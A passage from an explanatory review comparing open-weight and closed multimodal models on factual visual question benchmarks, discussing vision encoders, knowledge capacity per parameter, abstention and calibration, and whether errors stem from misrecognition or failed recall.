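Higher resolution helps most with reading. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares the same SigLIP 2 encoder at 224 and 384 pixels. The larger size raised scores from 15.7 to 24.6 on questions about documents and from 37.6 to 46.6 on questions about text in photographs, but by a point or less on two tests of general visual questions. None of these tests covers naming rare things, where small details might matter more than in general questions.

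Developers often freeze the encoder, which prevents it from learning to notice new details while the rest of the model trains. The evidence on whether this does harm is mixed:

- *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes freezing as having "essentially no impact on quality" in its setup.
- *GranViT* (2025) reports no significant gain from further training of an encoder that had already learned fine detail.
- *FineViT* (2026) reports that unfreezing helps most on tasks that depend on small regions, such as reading charts and locating objects, and that a frozen encoder is good enough for general tasks.
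- *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports large gains from training Gemma 4's encoder, but for a model that produces vectors for search, not answers.

Freezing the encoder does not prevent a model from recalling facts about what it recognises, since Gemma 3, whose encoder is frozen, showed no loss of factual recall in Venhoff and colleagues' comparison. Freezing could still limit what the model recognises.

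An encoder's earlier training may matter more than whether it is frozen. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that training an encoder to match images with captions, as in CLIP, separates similar categories better than training it to generate or reconstruct content. It also found that matching detailed images with vague text can weaken this ability. A caption such as "a white dog" may therefore harm the encoder as well as the backbone. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing LLaVA's usual encoder with a stronger one raised scores on fine-grained categories by 4.5 points, provided that the connector was first trained separately.

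Zhang and colleagues showed with a probe that, even in LLaVA, the encoder was not the main limit for common categories. Nobody has shown the same for the rare species and products in WorldVQA.

Encoder-free models help separate the effect of the encoder's design from that of its training. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models with and without a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. They measured how much a picture helped each model predict the accompanying text, and how much of that help remained after they shuffled the picture's patches. With shuffled pictures, the two kinds of model did about equally well on five of six image types. The encoder's advantage came from using the arrangement of the patches, above all to read text. When the models predicted digits in answers about documents, seeing the page raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but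 by only 2 to 3 points without it.

An encoder with the same architecture but random starting parameters gave no such advantage during 8 billion tokens of training, so the benefit came from what SigLIP 2 had already learned. Large encoder-free models such as Gemma 4 12B extract nearly as much of this information as recent models with encoders do. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that separate encoders have no inherent advantage when the whole model is trained from scratch.

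Removing the encoder could still reduce factual recall. The title of *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) indicates that the language model then has to learn the encoder's job. If its early layers are used to identify what a picture shows, the late-recognition account predicts that they will be less able to retrieve facts about it. On that account, Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder, should lose more accuracy than the Gemma 4 models with encoders when a question shows its subject in a picture instead of naming it.

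## The case for model size and training to abstain

Two models with the same design and training data can still differ widely in how many false answers they give. The larger one may store more of the rare facts in that data. A model trained to reply "I don't know" may also make fewer false claims without having learned any more facts. On this view, closed models do better mainly because they are larger and decline to answer more often.

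The claims about size and abstention concern different numbers. A model answers a question correctly, answers it incorrectly or declines, so

incorrect = 100% − correct − declined

On WorldVQA, the largest Qwen3-VL gave wrong answers to 76.5% of the questions and GPT-5.1 to 59.2%. GPT-5.1's share of correct answers was only 1 point higher, so nearly all of its 17-point advantage came from declining to answer. Gemini 3 Pro gave 24.5 points fewer wrong answers than Qwen3-VL, and 23.9 of those points came from answering more questions correctly. Of the two explanations, only training to abstain could account for GPT-5.1's advantage, and only model size could account for Gemini's.

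### How many facts a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a text model can store. They invented people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained models on short biographies stating these facts. A model could not infer any fact from the others, so the researchers could calculate how many bits it must have stored to answer as well as it did. With 200 possible birth cities, for example, one person's city takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

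Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size or shape. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The five attributes take about 47 bits per person, so 14 billion bits would cover nearly 300 million people, not counting their names.

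At that capacity, even small open-weight models would have ample room for the birds and temples in WorldVQA, but rare facts do not appear 1,000 times in real training data, and most of the surrounding text is of little use. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was also junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. A 7-billion-parameter model would then hold about 350 million bits, one fortieth of the ideal figure. Adding a special marker at the start of useful passages cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

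The size explanation is hard to separate from the training-data explanation, since a small model fails to reproduce a rare fact partly because that fact appears so seldom in its training data.

Later estimates of capacity vary. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for a task with random labels. Both experiments measured how much random data a model memorised, not how many facts it can produce when asked, so they don't directly contradict the earlier figure of 2 bits. In all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the argument about size depends more on that than on the exact number of bits.

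People who run open-weight models on their own machines often compress them to save memory, storing each parameter in fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that using 8 bits per parameter didn't reduce how much knowledge a model could hold, but using 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. A heavily compressed copy may therefore hold less knowledge than the version on a leaderboard.

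### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers each contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* gives an estimate of 50 billion active parameters.

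For storing facts, total parameters seem to matter more than active ones. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Dense models of the same total size, which use all their parameters at once, could store only 1.3 times as much. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variance in 41 released models' accuracy on factual questions, and active parameters for 41%.

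### Accuracy rises with size

Li's test has 1,400 text questions at seven levels of obscurity, from national capitals to the specialities of little-cited computer scientists. The comparison covered 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points of accuracy, and size accounted for 91% of the variance. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests.

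The 91% is probably too high. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing ability, most of which also increased in size, and dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This filter removes some of the evidence against a link between size and knowledge. SimpleQA had no such filter, and size still accounted for 90% of the variance in its scores, although only ten models had both a known size and a published score.

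The link also held up in an outside check. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two critics who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the first version of Li's analysis. They found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and that an undocumented scoring choice in the code strongly affected the results. Size still accounted for 78% to 92% of the variance, depending on such choices.

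Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern on AA-Omniscience. Among open-weight models, accuracy rose clearly with total parameters, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. In November 2025, the two most accurate open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, were both very large. The smaller Llama 3.1 405B nevertheless beat the Kimi K2 models on the net index, because it abstained more often on questions it could not answer correctly.

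WorldVQA allows two comparisons between models of different sizes from the same developer. Qwen3-VL scored 17.7% with 32 billion parameters and 23.5% with 235 billion. GLM-4.6V scored 19.0%, and the smaller GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 14.8%. Both differences are too large to be due to chance. The larger Qwen model is a mixture of experts that uses 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense 32-billion version it outperformed. Its biggest gain over that version was on notable people, where its F-score was 26 rather than 13.

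The Qwen pair implies a gain of about 7 points for each tenfold increase in size, less than half the gain on Li's text questions. One pair is weak evidence for a general rate, but it allows a rough estimate. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the largest Qwen3-VL. At the Qwen rate, its extra size would add about 4 points on WorldVQA, and at Li's rate about 10. It actually leads by 23 points, so most of the lead must have another cause.

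Outsiders can't do this calculation for most closed models because the companies don't disclose their models' sizes. Grok 4, one of the two most accurate models on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, is an exception. Jackson and colleagues cite Elon Musk's statement that it has 3 trillion parameters.

Li tried to estimate the sizes of other closed models from how much they know. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, but Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after their corrections and did not trust that number either. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and the revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Better estimates of this kind would still not help explain the gap, since they assume the claim in question, that a model knows more because it is larger.

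### Large models that know less than smaller ones

Some models do not fit the trend. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters, but it scored on Li's test like a typical model with 18 billion. Nemotron-70B scored like one with 490 billion. On Li's fitted line, that puts Nemotron-70B more than 20 points ahead, even though it is the smaller model. If size were the main cause of factual accuracy, gaps like this should not occur.

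One reply is that a model may decline questions it could answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. At the fifth level of obscurity, the newer model declined 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. The lower score is more likely due to Anthropic making the newer model cautious than to the model losing so many facts. Li suggests that Llama 4 Scout's low score has the same cause. That is less convincing, because Scout does not always decline when it lacks the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scout invented a title, a year and a university when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation.

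A better reply is that size limits how much a model can store, and training determines how much of that space holds useful facts. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results with junk data, but accepting it means accepting much of the training-data explanation.

How much size matters depends on which models one compares. Li's models differ in size by a factor of more than 10,000, and over that range size matters more than any other difference between them. The open-weight models that compete with Gemini and GPT mostly have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. If the closed models are up to ten times larger, Li's trend predicts an advantage of up to 16 points on text questions. The models furthest from the trend were 12 or 13 points off it, so other differences between models can matter almost as much as a tenfold difference in size.

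### Why scoring rules reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing begins in pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but birthdays follow no such pattern. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A model that imitates its training text well will still state a date, because that text is full of confidently stated birthdays.

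The formal version compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a model has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half random errors, using only the probability it assigns to each. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, and the misclassification rate is how often it wrongly classifies a statement as valid or erroneous. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of errors, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays the model has never seen, it classifies statements about as well as chance, so the misclassification rate is near one half and the error rate is near 100%. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh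 from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Hallucination is not inevitable, since a model that always replies "I don't know" states nothing false, and later training can make a model abstain more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, most of which measure only accuracy. Guessing never lowers accuracy compared with abstaining, so a model that admits when it is unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

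They therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, and one prominent ranking has moved that way. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Under these weights, if a model answers half of the questions correctly and a quarter wrongly, and abstains on the rest, one more guess would raise its expected score only if it had more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

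The argument does not fully explain the gap between open-weight and closed models. Both kinds of developer compete on the same leaderboards, so both have the same reason to reward guessing. To explain the gap, developers of closed models must also have done more to discourage guessing, and Li's results suggest that some have. On the three most obscure levels, when Google's smaller open-weight Gemma models did not give a right answer, they gave a wrong one 89% to 97% of the time. The figure was as low as 10% for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged 11% for Claude models. But it was 98% to 99% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 and only 3% to 4% for the smallest GPT-5 models, so a developer can change this behavior from one generation to the next.

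### Declining and confidence on WorldVQA

The table gives percentages of all questions in WorldVQA's overall score.

| Model | Release | Correct | Declined | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 47.4 | 0.6 | 52.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 46.3 | 2.1 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 36.8 | 3.4 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 28.0 | 5.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 24.5 | 16.3 | 59.2 |
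| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open-weight | 23.5 | 0.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 20.0 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | Open-weight | 19.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 |

GPT-5.1 gave about as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4.5, although its accuracy was 12 points lower. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than GPT-5.1 but also wrong more often, because it declined to answer fewer questions. Both GPT models were right on about 29% of the questions they attempted, so GPT-5.2's higher accuracy may be due more to attempting extra questions than to greater knowledge.

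OpenAI's and Anthropic's models declined more often than the open-weight ones, as the abstention explanation predicts. Gemini 3 Pro did not, and it gave the fewest wrong answers of any closed model tested. The prompt did not tell the models they could abstain, so they may decline more often when a user asks them to answer only if sure.

To abstain well, a model needs some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking models to give a best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

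ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. If a model gives 80 answers at 95% confidence and gets half of them right, then gives 20 answers at 50% confidence and gets 8 right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 45 and 10 points, and the ECE is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 10 = 38 points.

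The open-weight Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error, at 37.9 points, followed by GPT-5.1 at 42.3 and Gemini 3 Pro at 44.0. The two versions of the largest Qwen3-VL were at 65 and 69. Gemini's higher accuracy accounts for most of its advantage over Qwen3-VL, but GPT-5.1's accuracy does not explain its low error. If GPT-5.1 had claimed 95% confidence every time, its accuracy of 24.5% would have given it an error of about 70 points, 28 points higher than its actual error. By the same comparison, Kimi's error was about 11 points lower than it would have been at constant 95% confidence, and Gemini's was about 4 points lower. GPT-5.1 was the only model that regularly reported low confidence.

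Low confidence is useful only if it accompanies wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues also measured how steeply accuracy rose with stated confidence, with a slope of 1 being ideal. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.55, Gemini 3 Pro 0.54, GPT-5.1 0.40 and the two Qwen3-VL versions about 0.25. GPT-5.1 reported low confidence more often than Kimi K2.5, but its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right.

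Gemini 3 Pro would have gained little from declining to answer when its stated confidence was low, because that confidence was at least 95% on more than 85% of the questions. If it had answered only those, and they had included every question it could get right, it would still have given false answers to about 38% of all the questions in the test.

### Current hallucination rates

AA-Omniscience is a better test of abstention because it instructs models to answer only when they know, although it has no images. Its November 2025 results showed that a model can answer few questions correctly and still make few false claims. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. But Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%, so Haiku gave false answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Both models are closed. The open-weight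 Llama 3.1 405B also guessed less than GPT-5, with a hallucination rate of 51%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer version of the test, drops questions that had become too easy. The most accurate model on it is Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, with 79% correct and a net index of 67. It therefore gives false answers to about 12% of the questions, or more than half of the 21% it does not get right, so it still often guesses when it does not know.

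Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters. It gave false answers to at most about 8% of the questions, fewer than Claude Fable 5.2 did, and a model that small probably did so by declining to answer most of them. Gemini 4's low rate also shows that a developer can change course quickly, since in November 2025 Jackson and colleagues reported a rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's.

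It is unclear how far this caution extends to pictures. The questions in AA-Omniscience name their subject, so a model only has to judge whether it remembers the fact. A model shown a photograph of an unfamiliar bird must also recognise that it cannot identify the bird. Gemini 3 Pro's near-certainty on WorldVQA suggests that models have been much worse at this.

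## Do models fail to recognise or to recall?

The explanations for the gap predict errors at different steps. If open-weight models have seen too few captioned photographs, they should struggle to name what a picture shows. Late recognition should reduce accuracy only after a model has identified what is shown. A model too small to hold rare facts should get them wrong even when the question names the subject and includes no picture. Knowing which step fails would therefore rule out some causes without access to a closed model's training data.

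### The same questions with and without the picture

Wang and colleagues ask each of the 500 questions in VisualSimpleQA twice, first with a picture and then in words alone. One question is about the year the brand on a large billboard announced its commitment to precious metals. The text-only version names the brand, Piaget, instead of showing the billboard. A model that gives the correct answer, 1957, only to the text-only version has stored the fact but did not reach it from the picture.

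To compare models that know different amounts, Wang and colleagues calculate the share of its score that a model loses when it has to use the picture. They call this relative degradation:

RD = (score in words − score with picture) / score in words

The table gives results in percent for eight of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Release | In words | With picture | Relative degradation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
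| GPT-4o | Closed | 77.6 | 67.6 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 77.4 | 61.4 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 72.8 | 64.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open-weight | 63.4 | 51.2 | 19.2 |
| Molmo-72B | Open-weight | 64.4 | 46.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Open-weight | 62.0 | 37.0 | 40.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Open-weight | 52.4 | 37.4 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Open-weight | 50.0 | 40.8 | 18.4 |

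On questions with pictures, GPT-4o scores 16.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best open-weight model in the test. A model's picture score is its text score multiplied by 1 − RD, the share of the text score that remains when pictures are used. That share is 0.871 for GPT-4o and 0.808 for Qwen.

If Qwen matched GPT-4o's 77.6% on text-only questions but still kept only 0.808 of its score when pictures were added, it would get 77.6 × 0.808 = 62.7% with pictures, 11.5 points more than it actually got. Raising the share it keeps to GPT-4o's 0.871 would add the other 4.9 points. Raising the share first instead gives 63.4 × 0.871 = 55.2%, a gain of 4.0 points, and matching GPT-4o's text-only score then adds the other 12.4. Weaker answers to text-only questions therefore account for 70% to 75% of the gap.

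This result depends on assuming that models lose a proportion of their score. Subtracting the scores instead gives a loss of 10.0 points for GPT-4o and 12.2 for Qwen, so the pictures would account for only 2.2 points of the gap. The estimate of 4.0 to 4.9 points is also subject to chance. Its 95% margin of error would be about ±4 even if neither model correctly answered from the picture any question it got wrong in words, treating the two models' errors as independent.

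The split also depends on which models are compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost a slightly larger share than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so its whole lead over Qwen comes from the questions in words. Some of Claude's loss reflects caution, since it declined to answer 7.6% of questions in words and 12.6% of those with pictures. Qwen2-VL-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which have the same developer and size, are 1.4 points apart on questions in words but 14.2 points apart on those with pictures.

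On the 129 hardest questions, GPT-4o lost 34% of its accuracy when the questions used pictures instead of words, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 28%. GPT-4o's lead shrank from 17.8 points with words to 9.3 with pictures. The subset is small, but it shows no sign that Qwen's handling of pictures becomes the main problem as questions get harder.

Relative degradation also measures more than recognition. Only 41% of the questions require identifying something specific, such as a particular person, place or artwork. For the rest, a general category such as "panda" is enough. In most of the pictures the relevant part is small, so a model may lose points because it overlooks a detail. It may also recognise the subject but fail to recall the fact.

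### A test with the opposite result

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on SimpleVQA and got a different ranking. They paired each question with a simpler one about identity, so "In what year was the person in the image born?" went with "Who is the person in the image?" They then tested three models on 569 questions that differed from their paired identity questions. Each model answered the original question, the identity question, and the original question with the identity given as a hint.

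| Model | Original question | Identity question | Original with identity supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7 | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 55.4 | 55.7 | 70.0 |

GPT-4o scored highest on the original questions but lowest once the models were given the identifying fact. On these figures, the open-weight models store at least as much of the relevant knowledge as GPT-4o, but their accuracy drops more when they have only the picture. Yet they were not clearly worse at naming what was pictured, and Qwen scored highest on the identity questions. With 569 questions, the difference between two models has a margin of error of nearly ±6 points, so only InternVL's 8-point lead over GPT-4o in the last column is clearly more than chance.

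All three models scored higher on the 569 questions than on SimpleVQA as a whole, GPT-4o by 9 points, although Cheng and colleagues describe these questions as difficult. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the conflict with VisualSimpleQA. SimpleVQA's filter for removing easy questions is a more likely explanation, because it used GPT-4o and three other closed models but not Qwen or InternVL, and VisualSimpleQA has no such filter.

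By a rough calculation, the filter could easily have produced Qwen's small lead over GPT-4o, and perhaps InternVL's. Testing against the four models removed 1,108 questions. If these were spread evenly, about 311 would belong with the 569. Restoring those 311 and counting them all as correct for GPT-4o would raise its score with the identity supplied from 62% to about 75%. Qwen would then fall behind if it got fewer than 95% of the restored questions right, and InternVL if it got fewer than 85% right.

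Removing the easy questions could hardly have hidden a lead as large as GPT-4o's on VisualSimpleQA. For GPT-4o to lead Qwen by 14 points again once those questions were restored, Qwen would have to fail nearly half of them even with the identity supplied, though four closed models had found them all easy. Other differences between the two sets of questions must contribute. Language may have helped InternVL, which did better in Chinese, but not Qwen.

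The ranking of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B also changes within a single benchmark. In *M³-VQA*, GPT-4o scored higher on questions that need one fact (51.6% to 47.9%), but Qwen scored higher overall (32.6% to 27.5%) because most of the questions need a chain of facts. Many of the pictures in that test show celebrities, whom GPT-4o may decline to name. There is therefore no good reason to apply the percentages from the VisualSimpleQA split to other tests, since they come from two old models and 500 particular questions.

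### What goes wrong most often

In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied errors in models that reason in words before they answer. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a benchmark of facts about pictured people, places and works. For each wrong answer, a judge model read the reasoning to see what the model had taken the picture to show. On average, 76.3% of the errors were misrecognitions. When the researchers replaced the picture with the name of its subject, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

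Multiplying the two figures shows that about 65% of all errors began with a misrecognition and disappeared once the model had the name. About 12% began with a misrecognition and remained even with the name. In the other 24%, the model identified the thing correctly but still gave a wrong answer.

The 65% figure is probably somewhat too high, because these models' answers vary between attempts and some wrong answers would have been right on a second try with the same picture. Misrecognition is also common when the final answer is correct. Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.9% of the ViQuAE questions correctly but correctly named only 41.6% of the things pictured when asked directly. The wording of a question must often help, or a wrong name must sometimes lead to the right fact.

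Min and colleagues then tested what kind of information helps a model recognise what a picture shows. They used pictures that a model had named correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. They took a failed attempt, inserted a sentence just before the first wrong name, and let the model continue. The sentence either gave a distinctive clue, such as the domed stadium that identifies a campus as Syracuse University, or described the picture in general terms. Compared with inserting nothing, the clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points and the general description raised it by 2.1. When the sentence came after the wrong name, a clue added 7.2 points and a description added nothing.

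So these models have often learned the link between a detail and a name but do not pick out the detail. This result rests on a narrow set of clues. A stronger model that had the answer chose them, and the researchers kept a clue only if another strong model could name the thing from it alone. Min and colleagues found such clues for only 30% of the pictures in WorldVQA's English questions. The experiment also leaves out everything that a model never manages to name.

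Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which step fails. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on PopVQA questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and on a second set about plant and animal species. The models failed the recognition test on 6% to 26% of the species questions. On another 51% to 64%, they passed the test but answered wrongly both from the picture and when the question named the species. On PopVQA, the figures were 9% to 23% and about 37%.

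Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers test recognition. Vo and colleagues put the right name in the question ("Is the plant in the image [name]?") and counted the subject as recognised if the model answered yes to that name and no to three random alternatives of the same general type. A model can pass this test without being able to produce the name itself. Cohen and colleagues, who made PopVQA, had models name each subject unaided. Qwen2-VL succeeded on 3,143 of 15,395 pictures, or about 20%, whereas every model in Vo and colleagues' study passed the yes-or-no test on at least 77% of the study's PopVQA questions. The models and samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) compares this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, because models often have knowledge of an entity that they can use to choose among candidates but not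 to name it unaided.

A stricter recognition test would not fully resolve the conflict. The models in Vo and colleagues' study got more than half of the species questions wrong even when given the name, so better recognition would not have helped on those questions. In Min and colleagues' study, however, naming the subject fixed most of the misrecognitions. Facts about obscure species are probably harder to recall than the facts in ViQuAE, and Min and colleagues' models could reason before answering, which seems to help with recall. The most common type of error therefore depends on whether a benchmark's pictures or its facts are more obscure.

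Some questions fit neither type. *Beyond Entity Recognition* includes questions about how something looks in a photograph other than the one shown, such as what a person wore at a particular event. Supplying names raised accuracy by about 39 points on questions about the picture shown, but by only about 1 point on questions about a different photograph. A model can identify a person correctly and still lack information about how they looked in the other photograph.

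### Failures after correct recognition

Ashok and colleagues found that models can recognise an entity and still fail to recall a fact about it. This is compatible with Min and colleagues' finding that most errors are misrecognitions, because Ashok and colleagues, like Venhoff and colleagues, excluded every question on which the model failed to recognise the entity. Such studies can show how severe the loss of recall is after recognition, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

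In PopVQA, Qwen2-VL could name what was shown in only a fifth of the pictures. For those, it answered 47.6% of questions correctly from the name and 43.3% from the picture. That difference of 4.3 points amounts to about one lost correct answer per 100 pictures overall. Qwen2-VL could not name what was shown in the other 80. If it would have answered even a third of the questions about those correctly from the name, it lost around 26 correct answers by failing to recognise them. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a much larger loss after recognition, 17.7 points, but it could name what was shown in only 6% of the pictures, so it also lost about one answer per 100 this way.

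Reasoning usually reduces the loss after recognition further, so the 24% of errors that Min and colleagues found after correct recognition may mostly involve facts that the models had not learned or could not retrieve even when given a name.

### The commonest error and the gap between models

The cause of most errors may not explain the difference between two models. Suppose models X and Y each answer 100 questions and each fail to recognise the subject of 40. Of the remaining 60, X recalls the right fact for 54 and Y for 40. Misrecognition causes most of the errors in both models (40 out of 46 for X and 40 out of 60 for Y), but the 14-point gap between them comes entirely from recall.

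All four of Min and colleagues' models are open-weight, so their 76.3% figure describes failures in open-weight models and doesn't explain why closed ones do better. The same is true of Vo and colleagues' results. VisualSimpleQA compares both groups, and most of GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-72B on it comes from recall. WorldVQA contains only naming questions, so any gap there comes almost entirely from recognition, apart from differences in how often models decline to answer. A developer who wants fewer errors should probably work on recognition first, but it doesn't follow that recognition explains a closed model's lead on questions that also require a fact.

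Closed models may also have less of a lead left on questions that need both recognition and recall. In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.1% without outside help and the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B scored 54.2%. With 30,000 questions, that difference is too large to be chance, but it is far smaller than the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on VisualSimpleQA.

### What a recognition failure leaves open

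A model may fail to name a warbler because it trained on too few captioned photographs of the bird, because its encoder lost the distinguishing details, or because its backbone never stored the name. All three causes produce the same wrong answer, but in the first two cases the model would answer correctly if the user typed the name. Min and colleagues' 84.9% is therefore equally consistent with too few captioned photographs and with a weak encoder. The probes of LLaVA suggest that the training data is the cause, but only for common categories.

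A recognition failure can also have a cause other than data or architecture. Qwen3.5-9B mistook an aerial photograph of the Dead Sea for the Sea of Galilee because it judged the lake by its shape and took the evaporation ponds at one end for a system of channels. Min and colleagues then trained the model with rewards for mentioning distinctive details, and it identified the ponds and the lake correctly. They had excluded everything pictured in the tests from the training set and kept the encoder frozen, so neither new pictures of the lake nor a better encoder can explain the improvement. But this training did not correct most failures, and it raised the model's score on WorldVQA's English questions only from 20.5% to 22.3%.

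Errors on text-only questions narrow down the causes further because these questions bypass the image encoder and the connector. A weak encoder or late recognition therefore cannot explain the 11.5 to 12.4 points of GPT-4o's lead that come from such questions. That part of the lead could be due to differences in the two backbones' training text, size or later training, including any facts that Qwen's backbone lost while it was learning to use images.

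## What changes when only the data or only the architecture changes

Experiments that change only one part of a model are expensive, so nearly all use small models. Most measure general ability rather than factual knowledge. According to *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, two well-known examples from 2024, MM1 and Prismatic, relied mainly on tests of language and reasoning.

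### Replacing the parts of LLaVA one at a time

That February 2026 study, by a team at Stanford University, comes closer to measuring factual knowledge. The team followed the recipe for LLaVA-1.5-7B, changed one part at a time, and tested whether each model could pick the right name for a photograph from five options. The photographs came from ImageNet and from collections of 102 kinds of flower, 37 breeds of cat and dog, and 101 dishes. A CLIP model chose the four wrong names that best fitted each photograph. The team also measured general ability as the average score on three tests (MMMU, MMBench and MMStar). The released LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 59.3% on naming, where guessing would score 20%, and 41.8% on general ability.

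The naming test covers recognition but not recall, and it is easier than WorldVQA because the right name is always among the options.

The table shows the average effect of each change, in percentage points. The last column gives the number of model pairs in each average.

| Change | Naming | General ability | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language backbone: Vicuna-7B to Qwen2-7B | +7.5 | +7.4 | 6 |
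| Vision encoder: CLIP to DFN-CLIP, with caption training | +4.5 | +1.2 | 5 |
| Caption training: none to LLaVA's captions | +4.0 | +2.1 | 4 |
| Caption training: none to PixMo's captions | +2.4 | +2.5 | 4 |
| Backbone during caption training: frozen to trainable | +5.5 | +0.2 | 2 |
| Instruction data for Qwen2-VL-7B: LLaVA's to Qwen's own | +2.4 | +1.3 | 1 |

Replacing the Vicuna backbone with Qwen2 had the largest effect. The two models are about the same size, so most of the gain must come from how their developers trained them. The effect varied widely by subject. Qwen2 raised scores by about 13 points on pets and on dishes and by 5 on ImageNet, but lowered them by 1 on flowers. Since the photographs, encoders and captions stayed the same, Qwen2 may have learned more from text about dog breeds and food than Vicuna had.

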